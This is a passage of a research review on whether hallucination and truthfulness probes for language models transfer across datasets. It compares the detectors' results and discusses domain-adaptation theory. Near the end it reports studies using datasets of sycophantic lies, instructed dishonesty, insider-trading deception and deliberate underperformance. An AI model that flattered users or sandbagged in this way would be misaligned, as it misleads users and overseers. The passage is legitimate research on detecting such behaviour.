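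The TDGNet paper reports that TDGNet substantially outperforms CCS across all transfers, by 0.08 on average, but the mean difference over the 12 transfers in its results matrix is about 0.05. In the transfer from mathematics to CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge), TDGNet scored lower than CCS, 0.49 against 0.52. From mathematics to TriviaQA, TDGNet scored 0.55 and CCS scored 0.50, which is chance level.

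CCS scored no more than 0.60 on any of the four datasets even in-domain, so it had little to lose and was never a demanding rival. The untrained methods that Hemmat and colleagues ran on the same datasets, with the same model, make a harder test:

| Target | CCS, transferred | TDGNet, transferred | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.51–0.54 | 0.55–0.61 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
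| CommonsenseQA | 0.51–0.55 | 0.49–0.59 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | 0.50–0.53 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| TriviaQA | 0.50–0.59 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Semantic entropy beats the transferred TDGNet in 11 of the 12 cases. It is slower because it needs five answers to each question, so a user who needs speed might still prefer TDGNet. Perplexity needs only one answer, and it beats every transferred TDGNet on mathematics and CommonsenseQA but does worse than all of them on HotpotQA and TriviaQA. So TDGNet transfers better than CCS, but for a new kind of question it would be hard to recommend over methods that need no training.

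### A win over the trained rival and a tie with confidence

*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* compares its transferred detectors with an untrained baseline. Its detector, GURI, needs only the ten most likely tokens at each step and their probabilities, which some commercial services return with an answer. LOS-Net, a competing trained detector, uses the probabilities but not the tokens they belong to. GURI uses both, so it can distinguish a model that splits its probability between competing answers, such as "1912" and "1921", from one that splits it between synonyms, such as "film" and "movie". The untrained baseline, called Confidence, summarizes the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, for example by taking their mean or minimum.

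The experiment covers three language models and three datasets, and every detector trained on one combination is tested on all nine. These are the average scores when the dataset changes:

| Datasets | Language model | Transfers | Confidence | LOS-Net | GURI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between HotpotQA and TriviaQA | Same | 6 | 0.623 | 0.696 | 0.733 |
| Between HotpotQA and TriviaQA | Different | 12 | 0.623 | 0.572 | 0.621 |
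| Between NQ and the other two | Same | 12 | 0.591 | 0.530 | 0.529 |
| Between NQ and the other two | Different | 24 | 0.591 | 0.516 | 0.510 |

When only the dataset changes between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, GURI clearly outperforms both LOS-Net and the target model's own confidence. When the language model changes as well, GURI beats LOS-Net by 0.05 but only matches the target model's confidence. Without the Confidence column, that row would look like a success for GURI. Both trained detectors fall well behind Confidence in transfers to or from NQ, but in those transfers the supplied passage changes along with the dataset.

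The tie in the second row comes from averaging very different results. GURI beat Confidence in seven of the twelve transfers and lost in five. When it was trained on Ministral's answers to HotpotQA, GURI scored 0.733 on Gemma's answers to TriviaQA and 0.432 on Llama's. A user couldn't have predicted which score to expect.

Even this baseline is not perfectly matched. Confidence used labelled validation answers from the target to choose between mean, minimum and maximum, while the transferred detectors had no such labels. The models also had to generate 100 tokens even if their answer ended sooner, and the detectors received the whole sequence. If Confidence also covered that extra text, it may be weaker than a confidence score taken from the answer alone. The difference of 0.002 is too small to be reliable after correcting for either problem, so the safest reading is that GURI has no demonstrated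 advantage when both the model and the dataset change.

### The cost of rivals, and more modest claims

The practical objection to requiring direct comparison is that rerunning rival detectors takes a lot of work. Hemmat and colleagues had to rebuild one, CHARM, from its published description because no official code was available. They left out another, TraceDet, partly because its description didn't specify the tuning well enough to reproduce. A rebuilt detector may score poorly because of how it was rebuilt, and researchers have little incentive to tune a competitor as carefully as their own method. Treating detectors equally also takes many training runs. In the GURI experiments, each of the two trained detectors had 36 runs for each of nine combinations of model and dataset, or 324 runs per detector.

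This is a good reason to omit a rival whose code is missing, but a poor reason to omit untrained baselines, which need only one run per target. When Hemmat and colleagues timed 100 questions, including answer generation, perplexity took 426 seconds, TDGNet 442 and semantic entropy 2,101. Semantic entropy's running time would be a problem for a service with millions of users, but not for a paper with a few thousand test questions. Simple probes, such as Kossen and colleagues' logistic regressions, also take little compute once the activations are stored.

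A stronger defence is to make a narrower claim. "This probe, trained on TriviaQA, scored 0.80 on BioASQ" is a measurement, and it remains true whatever other detectors score. A company deciding whether to refit its existing detector for a new product can learn a lot from that detector's own transfer gap. HaloScope's transfer test can be defended in the same way, as a finding that directions from TriviaQA are still useful on TruthfulQA.

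The defence fails once a paper credits the method for the result. Saying that a detector holds up because of how it chooses tokens, or because it reads attention patterns, implies that a detector without that feature would have done worse. Testing that claim requires running such a detector on the same transfer, though it need not be a well-known rival. For HaMI, transferring HaMI*, which Niu and colleagues had already built, would show how much the sampled answers contribute.

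## Whether shared knowledge scope predicts transfer

A third view is that a detector is robust only for data similar to what its developers tested it on. A good transfer score between TriviaQA and NQ would then justify calling the detector robust for general-knowledge questions, but not for questions about medicine or law. A stronger version of this view holds that the similarity that matters is shared knowledge, so a detector fitted on trivia should work on other trivia but fail on case law.

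There are two reasons to expect shared knowledge scope to predict transfer. A language model may store legal facts and chemical facts in different parts of the network, so failing to recall one would leave different traces from failing to recall the other. Kossen and colleagues also suggest that a probe may learn which subjects the model often gets wrong, and what it learns about some subjects might not apply to others.

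Testing a detector on trivia plainly doesn't test it on medicine, so the cautious half of the view is hard to dispute. The ambitious half, that shared knowledge predicts transfer, would be much more useful, because developers could tell where a detector will work by looking at what the questions are about.

### TriviaQA and TruthfulQA

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLaG*, report a pattern that seems to fit. They start from the idea that hallucinations have several causes, so no single scoring rule suits them all. For each answer, their detector, FLaG, combines the language model's activations with seven simple statistics, most of them about how probable the model found its own tokens. It compares the result with 64 learned prototypes, each standing for a group of answers, and gives group g a weight π that grows with the answer's resemblance to that group's prototype. Each group has its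 own scoring rule, and FLaG combines the 64 scores into one truthfulness score:

s = log[π₁·exp(s₁) + π₂·exp(s₂) + … + π₆₄·exp(s₆₄)]

Suppose there were only two groups, and their rules gave an answer the scores 2 and −1. The combined score would be 1.90 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.07 with the weights reversed.

Ye and colleagues fitted FLaG on each of four datasets and tested it on the others. They report that its scores stayed close to its in-domain scores, and that transfer was generally stronger between datasets with similar distributions. Their example is TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which they call similar because both ask knowledge-seeking questions that need no supporting passage.

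That reason is at least half about format. The other two datasets, CoQA and TyDiQA-GP, both supply a passage, so TriviaQA and TruthfulQA would form a natural pair even if their questions had no facts in common. The facts they cover also differ. *Grad Detect* (2026) describes TriviaQA as 95,000 questions and answers by trivia enthusiasts on diverse topics, and TruthfulQA as 817 questions meant to draw out common misconceptions, in 38 categories that include health, law, finance and politics. A trivia question mostly tests whether the model has stored a fact, while a TruthfulQA question tests whether it will repeat a popular falsehood.

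Ye and colleagues also found that transfer did not collapse between TriviaQA and TyDiQA-GP, which differ in both format and knowledge. If this result holds, neither similar format nor shared knowledge matters very much for FLaG's transfer. However, they discuss transfer only for FLaG and don't compare it with another detector.

### Six domains, five language models

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports much larger differences. Vaddi and Vaddi studied "H-neurons", a group of under 0.1% of a language model's feed-forward neurons whose activity predicts hallucination. Earlier researchers had found these neurons with TriviaQA and checked them on related question-answering sets. Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether they also predict hallucination in other fields.

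The study put 1,000 questions from each of six domains to five language models with three to eight billion parameters. It computed a contribution score for every neuron by multiplying the neuron's activation by the length of the weight vector through which it affects the rest of the network. It then fitted a logistic regression for each domain to predict from these scores which answers were wrong, with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons with nonzero weights are that domain's H-neurons.

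Each of the six classifiers then went through a test on all six domains, which gives a matrix T for each language model, where T[i,j] is the AUROC of a classifier fitted on domain i and tested on domain j. With D domains, Vaddi and Vaddi define the transfer gap as

Δ = (1/D) × Σ T[i,i] − (1/(D(D−1))) × Σ T[i,j], where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j

This is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of everything else. Every target counts equally in both means, so a domain with hard questions lowers both and can't create a gap by itself. These are the individual scores, as means over the five models:

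| Fitted on | Task | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | TriviaQA, free answer | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | Pick the right holding of a case from five | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | Label a sentence's sentiment, three options | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
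| Science | School science, four options | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | Judge an action, two options | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | Say whether code is vulnerable, two options | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The mean is 0.783 on the diagonal and 0.563 off it, a gap of 0.220, and the gap was at least 0.160 for every model. On these data, a detector fitted on trivia is close to useless for anything else. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that developers need to calibrate such detectors separately for each domain.

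The transfer matrix is convincing evidence against fitting one detector and using it everywhere, but much weaker evidence that differences in knowledge are why transfer fails. Moving from TriviaQA to the financial dataset changes the subject, but it also changes the task from recalling facts to labelling sentiment, and the answer format from free text to a choice of three words. Almost every pair of datasets in the matrix differs in all three ways at once.

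The labels also change meaning. The experiment counts it as a hallucination when the model calls a sentence of financial news neutral but annotators marked it positive, when its moral judgement differs from theirs, or when it misses a flaw in a piece of code. Orgad and colleagues' broad definition would cover these cases, but most people would call them classification mistakes. There is no obvious reason to expect a detector trained on errors in recalling facts to detect a misjudged tone.

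### The pair that did transfer

Transfer between law and school science is the exception in the matrix, scoring 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other, while the other 28 transfers average 0.553. For Mistral-7B, the two scores were 0.873 and 0.845, not far below the in-domain scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier trained on science did slightly better on law than the one trained on law, 0.754 against 0.747.

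Shared knowledge doesn't easily explain the transfer between case law and school science, which have very little knowledge in common. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both need structured logical reasoning, and that H-neurons may track types of reasoning rather than subjects. But these are also the only two datasets in the study with ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the answer options change with each question. The probes may have learned to detect a model's uncertainty between options. The experiment can't separate the effect of shared reasoning from that of shared format.

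A shared format isn't enough for transfer either. The moral and code tasks both have two fixed options, but transfer between them was 0.530 and 0.508. This is a weak counterexample, because detection on code barely worked even in-domain.

Some transfer scores were well below chance. For Nemotron-4B, the code classifier scored 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that the same neurons accompany errors in one domain and correct answers in the other. On two-option tasks, a bias toward one answer could also produce such scores. If a model says "yes" too often on one task, most of its errors there are "yes" answers, and a classifier can do well by detecting that the answer is "yes". On a task where the model says "no" too often, that classifier would tend to rank correct answers as more likely to be wrong than the actual errors. Computing AUROC separately for the "yes" and "no" answers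 would show whether this happened.

A single model's score in any one cell of the matrix is also weak evidence. The test sets held between 26 and 264 answers, and the smallest produced one of the oddest results. Llama's trivia classifier scored 0.876 on moral questions, higher than the 0.805 of the classifier fitted on them. Vaddi and Vaddi also give two in-domain estimates for Llama's financial classifier, 0.890 in the matrix and 0.662 in a robustness check, a difference as large as the overall gap. Averaged over all models and domains, the two sets of estimates agree closely (0.78 and 0.79), so the overall gap is probably sound.

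### Medical questions of two kinds

A better test would keep the subject fixed while something else changes. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with four medical datasets. MedMCQA uses questions from medical entrance exams, and MedQA uses questions from professional board exams. The other two datasets are parts of PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of biomedical research. One has 1,000 questions labelled by experts, and the other is much larger and was generated automatically. Vankadaru and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on the activations of one layer and tested it across all four datasets, for three medical language models and one general one.

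With BioMistral-7B, detectors trained on one PubMedQA set and tested on the other scored 0.737 and 0.764. Detectors trained on those sets and tested on the exam questions scored between 0.474 and 0.539, about chance. All of these questions are medical, so a developer judging by subject would have expected a reasonable result in both cases.

Meditron-7B gives a similar picture, with one difference:

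| Fitted on | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, automatic | PubMedQA, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.612 | 0.511 | 0.696 | 0.502 |
| MedQA | 0.530 | 0.582 | 0.496 | 0.502 |
| PubMedQA, automatic | 0.515 | 0.508 | 0.939 | 0.732 |
| PubMedQA, expert | 0.506 | 0.491 | 0.819 | 0.852 |

Detectors again transfer well between the PubMedQA sets but not from them to the exams. Here, though, they hardly transfer between the two exam sets, although these sets share a broad subject and a format. Part of the reason must be that the detectors barely work on exam questions even in-domain, at 0.612 and 0.582.

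The averages for each language model show how much depends on which model wrote the answers:

| Transfers | BioMistral | Meditron | PMC-LLaMA | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the PubMedQA sets | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Between the exam sets | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| From exams to PubMedQA | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| From PubMedQA to exams | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

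For every model, detectors fitted on PubMedQA did badly on exams, so a detector does not always transfer within a field such as medicine. Together with the law and science result, this means that a broadly shared subject is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer.

Knowledge scope predicts the BioMistral results quite well if "medicine" is divided into narrower scopes, but question format predicts them too. Exams test textbook knowledge about diseases and treatments, while PubMedQA questions are about what particular studies found. The two PubMedQA sets come from the same research literature, but their questions also have much the same format. If people can narrow the scopes after seeing the matrix, the theory can fit any results, so it is useful to a developer only when somebody fixes the scopes in advance.

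Neither theory explains the most surprising result in BioMistral's matrix. The detector fitted on MedQA scored 0.774 on the automatic PubMedQA set, slightly better than the detector fitted on the expert PubMedQA set, yet the detector fitted on automatic PubMedQA scored 0.474 on MedQA. The result did not hold for Meditron, where the MedQA detector scored 0.496 on the automatic set and the MedMCQA detector transferred fairly well. BioMistral also made unusually few errors on the automatic set, hallucinating on 4.5% of it compared with 57% of MedQA.

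### Why transfer can work in only one direction

Similarity is normally symmetric. If TriviaQA is like BioASQ, then BioASQ is equally like TriviaQA, and a theory based on similarity alone would predict about the same transfer both ways. Cavus and colleagues found something very different when they fitted H-neuron classifiers to Gemma 3 4B's answers on three open-ended question sets:

| Fitted on | TriviaQA | NQ | BioASQ |
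|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.721 | 0.868 |
| NQ | 0.684 | 0.702 | 0.809 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.646 | 0.969 |

The score was 0.868 for transfer from TriviaQA to BioASQ and 0.626 for transfer from BioASQ to TriviaQA. The second transfer looks even worse at the classifier's own threshold, where its balanced accuracy was 0.502, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of hallucinated and correct answers that the classifier labels correctly.

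Much of this asymmetry arises because some target datasets are easier than others. BioASQ is very easy for these detectors, with an in-domain score of 0.969, and all three classifiers score highest on it. Measured against the target's in-domain score, the loss is 0.101 from TriviaQA to BioASQ and 0.185 in the other direction, so the difference between directions shrinks from 0.242 to 0.084. Between NQ and BioASQ, the asymmetry reverses, because the raw score is higher from NQ to BioASQ but the loss is also larger, at 0.160 compared with 0.056 in the other direction.

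The breadth of the source may explain some of what remains. Trivia collections include some questions about diseases and drugs, but a biomedical collection has none about film stars, so TriviaQA partly covers BioASQ's subject matter but not the reverse. Instead of measuring symmetric similarity, a developer could check whether the source covers the target. Breadth might also help for a reason that has little to do with facts, since a probe fitted on varied questions can't easily rely on a shortcut that works for only one type. A probe that found such a shortcut would be expected to score well in-domain and transfer poorly, as the BioASQ probe does, with an in-domain score of 0.969.

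Comparisons within a column support the idea of breadth. On TriviaQA, the NQ classifier beat the BioASQ classifier by 0.058, and on NQ, the TriviaQA classifier beat the BioASQ classifier by 0.075. But TriviaQA and NQ are the two general-knowledge sets, so shared knowledge scope predicts the same result.

This small experiment is better evidence for shared knowledge than the six-domain study, because the task stays much the same while the subject changes. The average loss across both directions is 0.05 between TriviaQA and NQ, 0.11 between NQ and BioASQ, and 0.14 between TriviaQA and BioASQ. The loss is smallest between the two general sets, as expected under the theory, and HaMI also had its largest drop on BioASQ. But the experiment used only one language model, and the in-domain score on NQ was 0.628 in one run and 0.702 in another. Cavus and colleagues' results make it plausible that knowledge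 has some effect when the format stays the same, but they don't show an effect large enough to predict a score from.

Training on a wide range of subjects isn't enough for transfer either. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes fitted only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 across eight language models when tested on science questions, common-sense questions and claims to verify. TruthfulQA covers 38 categories, but it is small and its questions all tend to produce the same kind of mistake. A probe may need training examples that vary in how answers go wrong, rather than in subject.

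### Shared skills

Orgad and colleagues had already proposed that transfer depends on whether datasets require similar skills, such as factual recall or common-sense reasoning. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, offer some support from a different kind of experiment, using only multiple-choice datasets.

Park and colleagues fitted two probes on each dataset. One predicts the correct option from the model's activations, and the other predicts the option the model will choose. When the two disagree, the model may hold information about the right answer that it does not use. They then adjusted the activations so that the signal for the model's choice matched the signal for the correct answer, and measured how often the model's choice agreed with the first probe.

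The transfer test used probes from one dataset to adjust the model on another. With Llama 3.1 8B, most transfers achieved little, and those that worked were between datasets that need similar skills. Probes from a set of language and common-sense puzzles raised agreement on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, by 4.81 percentage points. Probes from TruthfulQA raised it by 5.72 points on BBQ-Age, which tests for stereotypes about age.

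The second pair is more interesting because its datasets cover different subjects, popular misconceptions and age stereotypes, but both require the model to avoid a tempting answer. Their formats also differ slightly, with four numbered options in one and three lettered options in the other. It is therefore hard to attribute the result to shared facts or matching answer symbols.

The results for different kinds of puzzles support the same conclusion. Park and colleagues transferred probes from mathematics to the language and common-sense set and checked which answers the model now got right. The model improved mostly on puzzles that require logic, such as working out dates, and not on those about film recommendations or puns on names.

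The gains were small, though. The same adjustment raised agreement by 12.5 to 22.2 points on GSM8k and BBQ-Age when the probes were fitted on the target. These figures also measure how well an intervention changes a model's choices, not how well a detector ranks its answers. Activations that are good for one purpose could be poor for the other, as Vankadaru and colleagues found when they tried to correct medical hallucinations by changing the neurons that best predicted them. Park and colleagues' results make skill a serious candidate for predicting transfer, but someone would need to repeat the experiments using AUROC as the measure.

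Even a shared task doesn't guarantee transfer. *Grounding Probes* trained probes on RAGTruth, which includes summaries but no dialogue, and tested them on HaluEval. The probes scored 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries.

Why an answer is false may matter more than its subject or task. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes fitted on any of five types of truth transferred well to the other four in Llama-3.3-70B, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, where a model says what the user wants to hear. Lying isn't the same as hallucination, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the poor transfer from TruthfulQA, where the errors come from popular misconceptions rather than gaps in memory.

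### Pairs that would separate knowledge from format

Most of the evidence so far comes from datasets that researchers picked because they were available, and those datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of shared knowledge scope. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) has the same problem. It finds that the direction separating hallucinated from correct answers is largely shared within a dataset and almost unrelated between datasets. This could be because the datasets contain different types of hallucination, or because their prompts, formatting and labels differ. The paper favors the first explanation because the signal is stable within each dataset. But prompts, formatting and labels are also constant within a dataset, so that stability doesn't favor either explanation.

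Testing whether shared knowledge scope predicts transfer requires changing one thing at a time. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) does this for form by fitting probes on simple factual statements and testing them on compound statements about the same topics, formed with "and" or "or". With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes transferred to both, but clearly better to "and" than to "or" on three topics. The facts were the same, so the difference must come from the form of the sentence or the logic it requires.

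Park and colleagues similarly kept the knowledge constant but changed the format. They applied probes trained on multiple-choice questions while Qwen2.5 7B gave free-form answers to questions from the same datasets. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 in the multiple-choice format. On GSM8k, it fell by 0.9 points, although it had risen by 1.8 in the multiple-choice format. Keeping the knowledge constant was therefore enough for transfer on TruthfulQA but not on GSM8k.

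For hallucination detectors, two datasets in two formats would do. A researcher could fit a detector on TriviaQA questions with free answers, then test it on four sets of new questions:

| | General trivia | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | TriviaQA | BioASQ |
| Multiple choice | TriviaQA with answer options added | BioASQ with answer options added |

If knowledge matters most, the detector should lose little on multiple-choice trivia and a lot on free-answer biomedicine. If format matters most, the losses should be reversed. The researcher would need an in-domain score for each of the four sets, because adding options makes the right answer easier to guess and changes how many answers are wrong. Repeating the test with BioASQ as the source would show whether breadth matters, especially if each dataset supplied the same number of training questions.

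This design does not vary the skill tested, since all four sets mainly test recall. Adding trivia questions that require combining two or three facts would change the skill while keeping the subject and format. An easier first step would be to test how well detectors transfer between MedQA and the legal questions that Vaddi and Vaddi used. Both sets are multiple-choice, but one covers medicine and the other law, so good transfer between them would be difficult to explain by shared knowledge.

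## Whether similarity can be measured in place of a transfer test

Measuring the similarity between datasets might reliably predict where a detector will work, which a shared subject or format does not. A developer who moves a detector to a new domain often has plenty of answers from it but no labels. Comparing those answers with the training data takes little work. If the comparison gave a number that predicted the transfer score, the developer could test the detector without labeling the new answers.

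### A limit on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a result that seems to promise such a number. They consider a classifier h from some class of classifiers, for instance all linear probes on one layer, and put an upper limit on its target error:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

The terms ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target answers that h classifies wrongly, so the result concerns errors at a fixed threshold rather than AUROC. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks with more unlabelled data.

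The divergence d compares the source and target inputs and ignores their labels. Any two classifiers from the class disagree on some fraction of the source inputs and some fraction of the target inputs. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of classifiers.

The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. It is small when one classifier would work well on both datasets.

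The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus the source and target errors of h*, which add up to λ.

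If the source error is 0.15, ½d is 0.10 and λ is 0.05, the target error can't exceed 0.30. If λ is 0.60 instead, the limit rises to 0.85, which rules out almost nothing. Making the inputs more alike could lower that limit only to 0.75.

A tighter proof would not remove this problem. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, construct a case where similar inputs do not help. In it, 200 points along a line alternate between the target and the source. Every source point has the label 0, every target point has the label 1, and the available classifiers are cut-offs that assign 1 to everything on their left. The share of target points in any stretch of the line is within one percentage point of the share of source points there, so the inputs look almost identical. But if the leftmost point is a target point, a cut-off that classifies the source perfectly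 gets at least 99 of the 100 target points wrong. They also prove that no learning method can avoid this problem without labels from the target, however it uses unlabelled data.

For hallucination detectors, a large λ would mean that similar activations accompany wrong answers in one dataset and correct answers in another. Vaddi and Vaddi found scores far below chance, which may be examples of this.

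Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues concede that estimating λ requires target labels, and that someone with enough of those would not need to transfer a classifier. They leave λ out of their experiments, which classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, because a classifier that weights words of praise and complaint should work for any product. It's much less obvious that one probe should recognise both a misremembered film role and a wrong drug dose.

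### Telling the datasets apart

The divergence is easier to estimate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues mix unlabelled source and target examples and train a new classifier to tell which dataset each one came from. If this classifier misidentifies a share e_S of the source examples and e_T of the target examples, the estimate is

d ≈ 2 × (1 − e_S − e_T)

A classifier that can only guess gets half of each wrong, which gives 0. One that gets 10% of each wrong gives 1.6, and a perfect one gives the maximum of 2.

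In the review experiments, apparel was the target and the sources were other types of product. The more distant sources produced higher target errors, so the estimate ranked them usefully. It was useless as a numerical limit on the error, because for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of guessing. The theorem also needs an upper limit on the divergence, but the estimate is a lower limit, because a better classifier might separate the datasets further.

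With hallucination probes, the estimate would probably be close to its maximum for most pairs of datasets. A classifier trained on thousands of activations should easily distinguish trivia from biomedicine, and it could probably distinguish TriviaQA from NQ by the style of the questions. If d is near 2 for both easy and hard pairs, it can't be used to distinguish them. The estimate also includes every difference between the datasets, even those that a particular detector ignores. And both d and λ are the same in either direction, so they can't explain asymmetric transfer.

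Distances have predicted the loss of performance better in other language tasks. *Domain Divergences* (2020) compares 12 distance measures with the loss in 130 transfers, across part-of-speech tagging, name recognition and sentiment analysis. Measures computed on a language model's representations of words in context were the best indicators, but older measures based on word frequencies were still reliable. In these tasks, the correct label for an input rarely depends on the dataset. A noun in a news report is usually still a noun in a medical paper, so λ is likely to be small and the distance between inputs is more likely to predict the loss.

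### How far the average answer moves

A simpler measure is the distance between the average activations of two datasets. *When Answers Stray from Questions* uses it to explain why its detector, QAOD, transfers well to BioASQ after training on TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ.

QAOD takes the activations at the last token of the question, h_Q, and at the last token of the answer, h_A. From the answer it subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the question:

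v = h_A − [(h_A·h_Q) / ‖h_Q‖²] × h_Q

If h_Q is (2, 0) and h_A is (3, 1), the question-aligned part is (3, 0) and v is (0, 1). The idea is that the subject of the question is represented mainly in the aligned part, so a classifier given only v should be less sensitive to a change of subject. A second version of QAOD also gives the classifier the question's activations.

The paper measures the change of dataset by the normalised centroid shift,

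‖μ_source − μ_target‖ / σ̄

where each μ is the average activation vector of a dataset and σ̄ is a measure of the typical spread. Nothing in this formula requires labels. In both language models for which the paper plots the shift, the aligned part moved furthest, the whole answer moved less, and v moved least.

These are the AUROC scores on BioASQ for the same two models, averaged over five training runs:

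| Language model | Detector | In-domain | Transfer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | SAPLMA | 0.781 | 0.514 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3-14B | QAOD, v only | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-14B | QAOD, v and question | 0.855 | 0.705 | 0.150 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | SAPLMA | 0.831 | 0.724 | 0.107 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | QAOD, v only | 0.800 | 0.768 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | QAOD, v and question | 0.859 | 0.739 | 0.120 |

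The version with v alone loses very little in transfer. Adding the question back raises the in-domain score but makes the loss much larger, which fits the idea that most of what changes between datasets is in the question. The paper's headline comparison comes from a single run, in which QAOD beat SAPLMA by 0.139 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Averaged over five runs, the lead was only 0.044, because SAPLMA's transfer scores varied a lot.

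It is hard to tell from this whether smaller shifts go with smaller losses. Only the whole answer and v have both a plotted shift and a transfer score from the same procedure. Of the two, v transfers better, by 0.106 on the smaller model and 0.052 on the larger one, as expected. But this comparison has only two points per model and one change of dataset, and the aligned part, which shifted most, has no transfer score. A classifier given the question and the whole answer, with nothing subtracted, came within 0.014 of QAOD on the larger model, which fits less well because its input still contained everything that had shifted.

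Two reasonable measures of the same change of dataset can also disagree about which representation changed more. The paper uses linear CKA to measure how strongly each set of activations aligns with dataset membership. Again, v has the lowest value, but the whole answer has a higher value than the aligned part (0.207 against 0.155 on Qwen3-14B), which reverses their order under the centroid shift.

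A large centroid shift is not by itself evidence that a linear probe will have a low transfer AUROC. If every activation in the target moves by the same vector c, a linear probe with weights w gives each answer the score w·x + w·c instead of w·x. This adds the same constant to every score, so the order and the AUROC stay the same, however long c is. QAOD's classifier is a small neural network rather than a linear probe, so a shift could still harm its ranking.

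QAOD still has an advantage over SAPLMA. But SINdex, an untrained method that compares the meanings of ten sampled answers, scored 0.805 and 0.814 on BioASQ with these two models, higher than either version of QAOD after transfer. QAOD is far faster because it needs only one answer.

### Truth probes on ten datasets

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares the probes instead of the datasets, and reports a measure of similarity that predicts transfer almost perfectly. Its experiments cover ten datasets. Five consist of true and false statements of different types:

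| Type | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | A judgement that an action is or is not wrong |

The first four have about 1,200 statements each. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to generate them along with false versions, then filtered the results by hand. The ethical set has 4,000 examples from an existing collection.

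Two more datasets concern lying. For sycophantic lies, the researchers recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions. They then asked again with a made-up biography of an expert who preferred one option, and collected the cases where the model switched to the expert's choice. The controls use the same question and biography, but the expert prefers the answer the model had already given. For the other dataset, the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie. The last three of the ten datasets are earlier tests of deception, on insider trading, role-play and deliberate underperformance.

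The main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B, with checks on smaller Llama and Qwen models. Each probe is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer, averaged over the tokens of the statement or answer. Every probe scored above 0.95 in-domain. Probes for each of the five truth types transferred well to the other types, reaching 0.99 from definitional to empirical statements. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on the dataset with inverted expectations. A probe trained on the inverted dataset scored about 0.28 on the truth types.

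A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best single probe. So there is a linear direction that works on all of them, although training on one dataset doesn't find it. When the researchers removed the shared directions from the activations, they could still fit probes that did well on one dataset but performed close to chance on the others. If a dataset contains both a general signal and one specific to that dataset, the labels don't favour the general one, and a probe will probably use some of each.

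One probe works on all ten datasets, which implies that λ is fairly small for each pair. Transfer to sycophantic lies still fails, so a small λ isn't sufficient for transfer, and by the theorem the divergence must be large in this case. But the divergence is probably also large between definitional and fictional statements, since their subjects make them easy to tell apart, and transfer between them is excellent. The theorem is consistent with both results, so it can't be used to predict whether transfer will succeed.

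Transfer also depended on the language model's training. Probes fitted on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, before they were trained as chat assistants. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. The two Qwen models showed a similar pattern, but only when the researchers used a stronger penalty on the probe's weights. A measure that compares only the datasets' wording or subjects would miss this difference, because the questions are the same for both versions.

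These results are only indirect evidence about hallucination. For the truth types, researchers put prewritten statements into the model's turn, whereas a hallucination detector has to judge the model's own errors. They also chose the layer that gave the best transfer among the truth types, which raises those scores somewhat.

### What the similarity between probes measures

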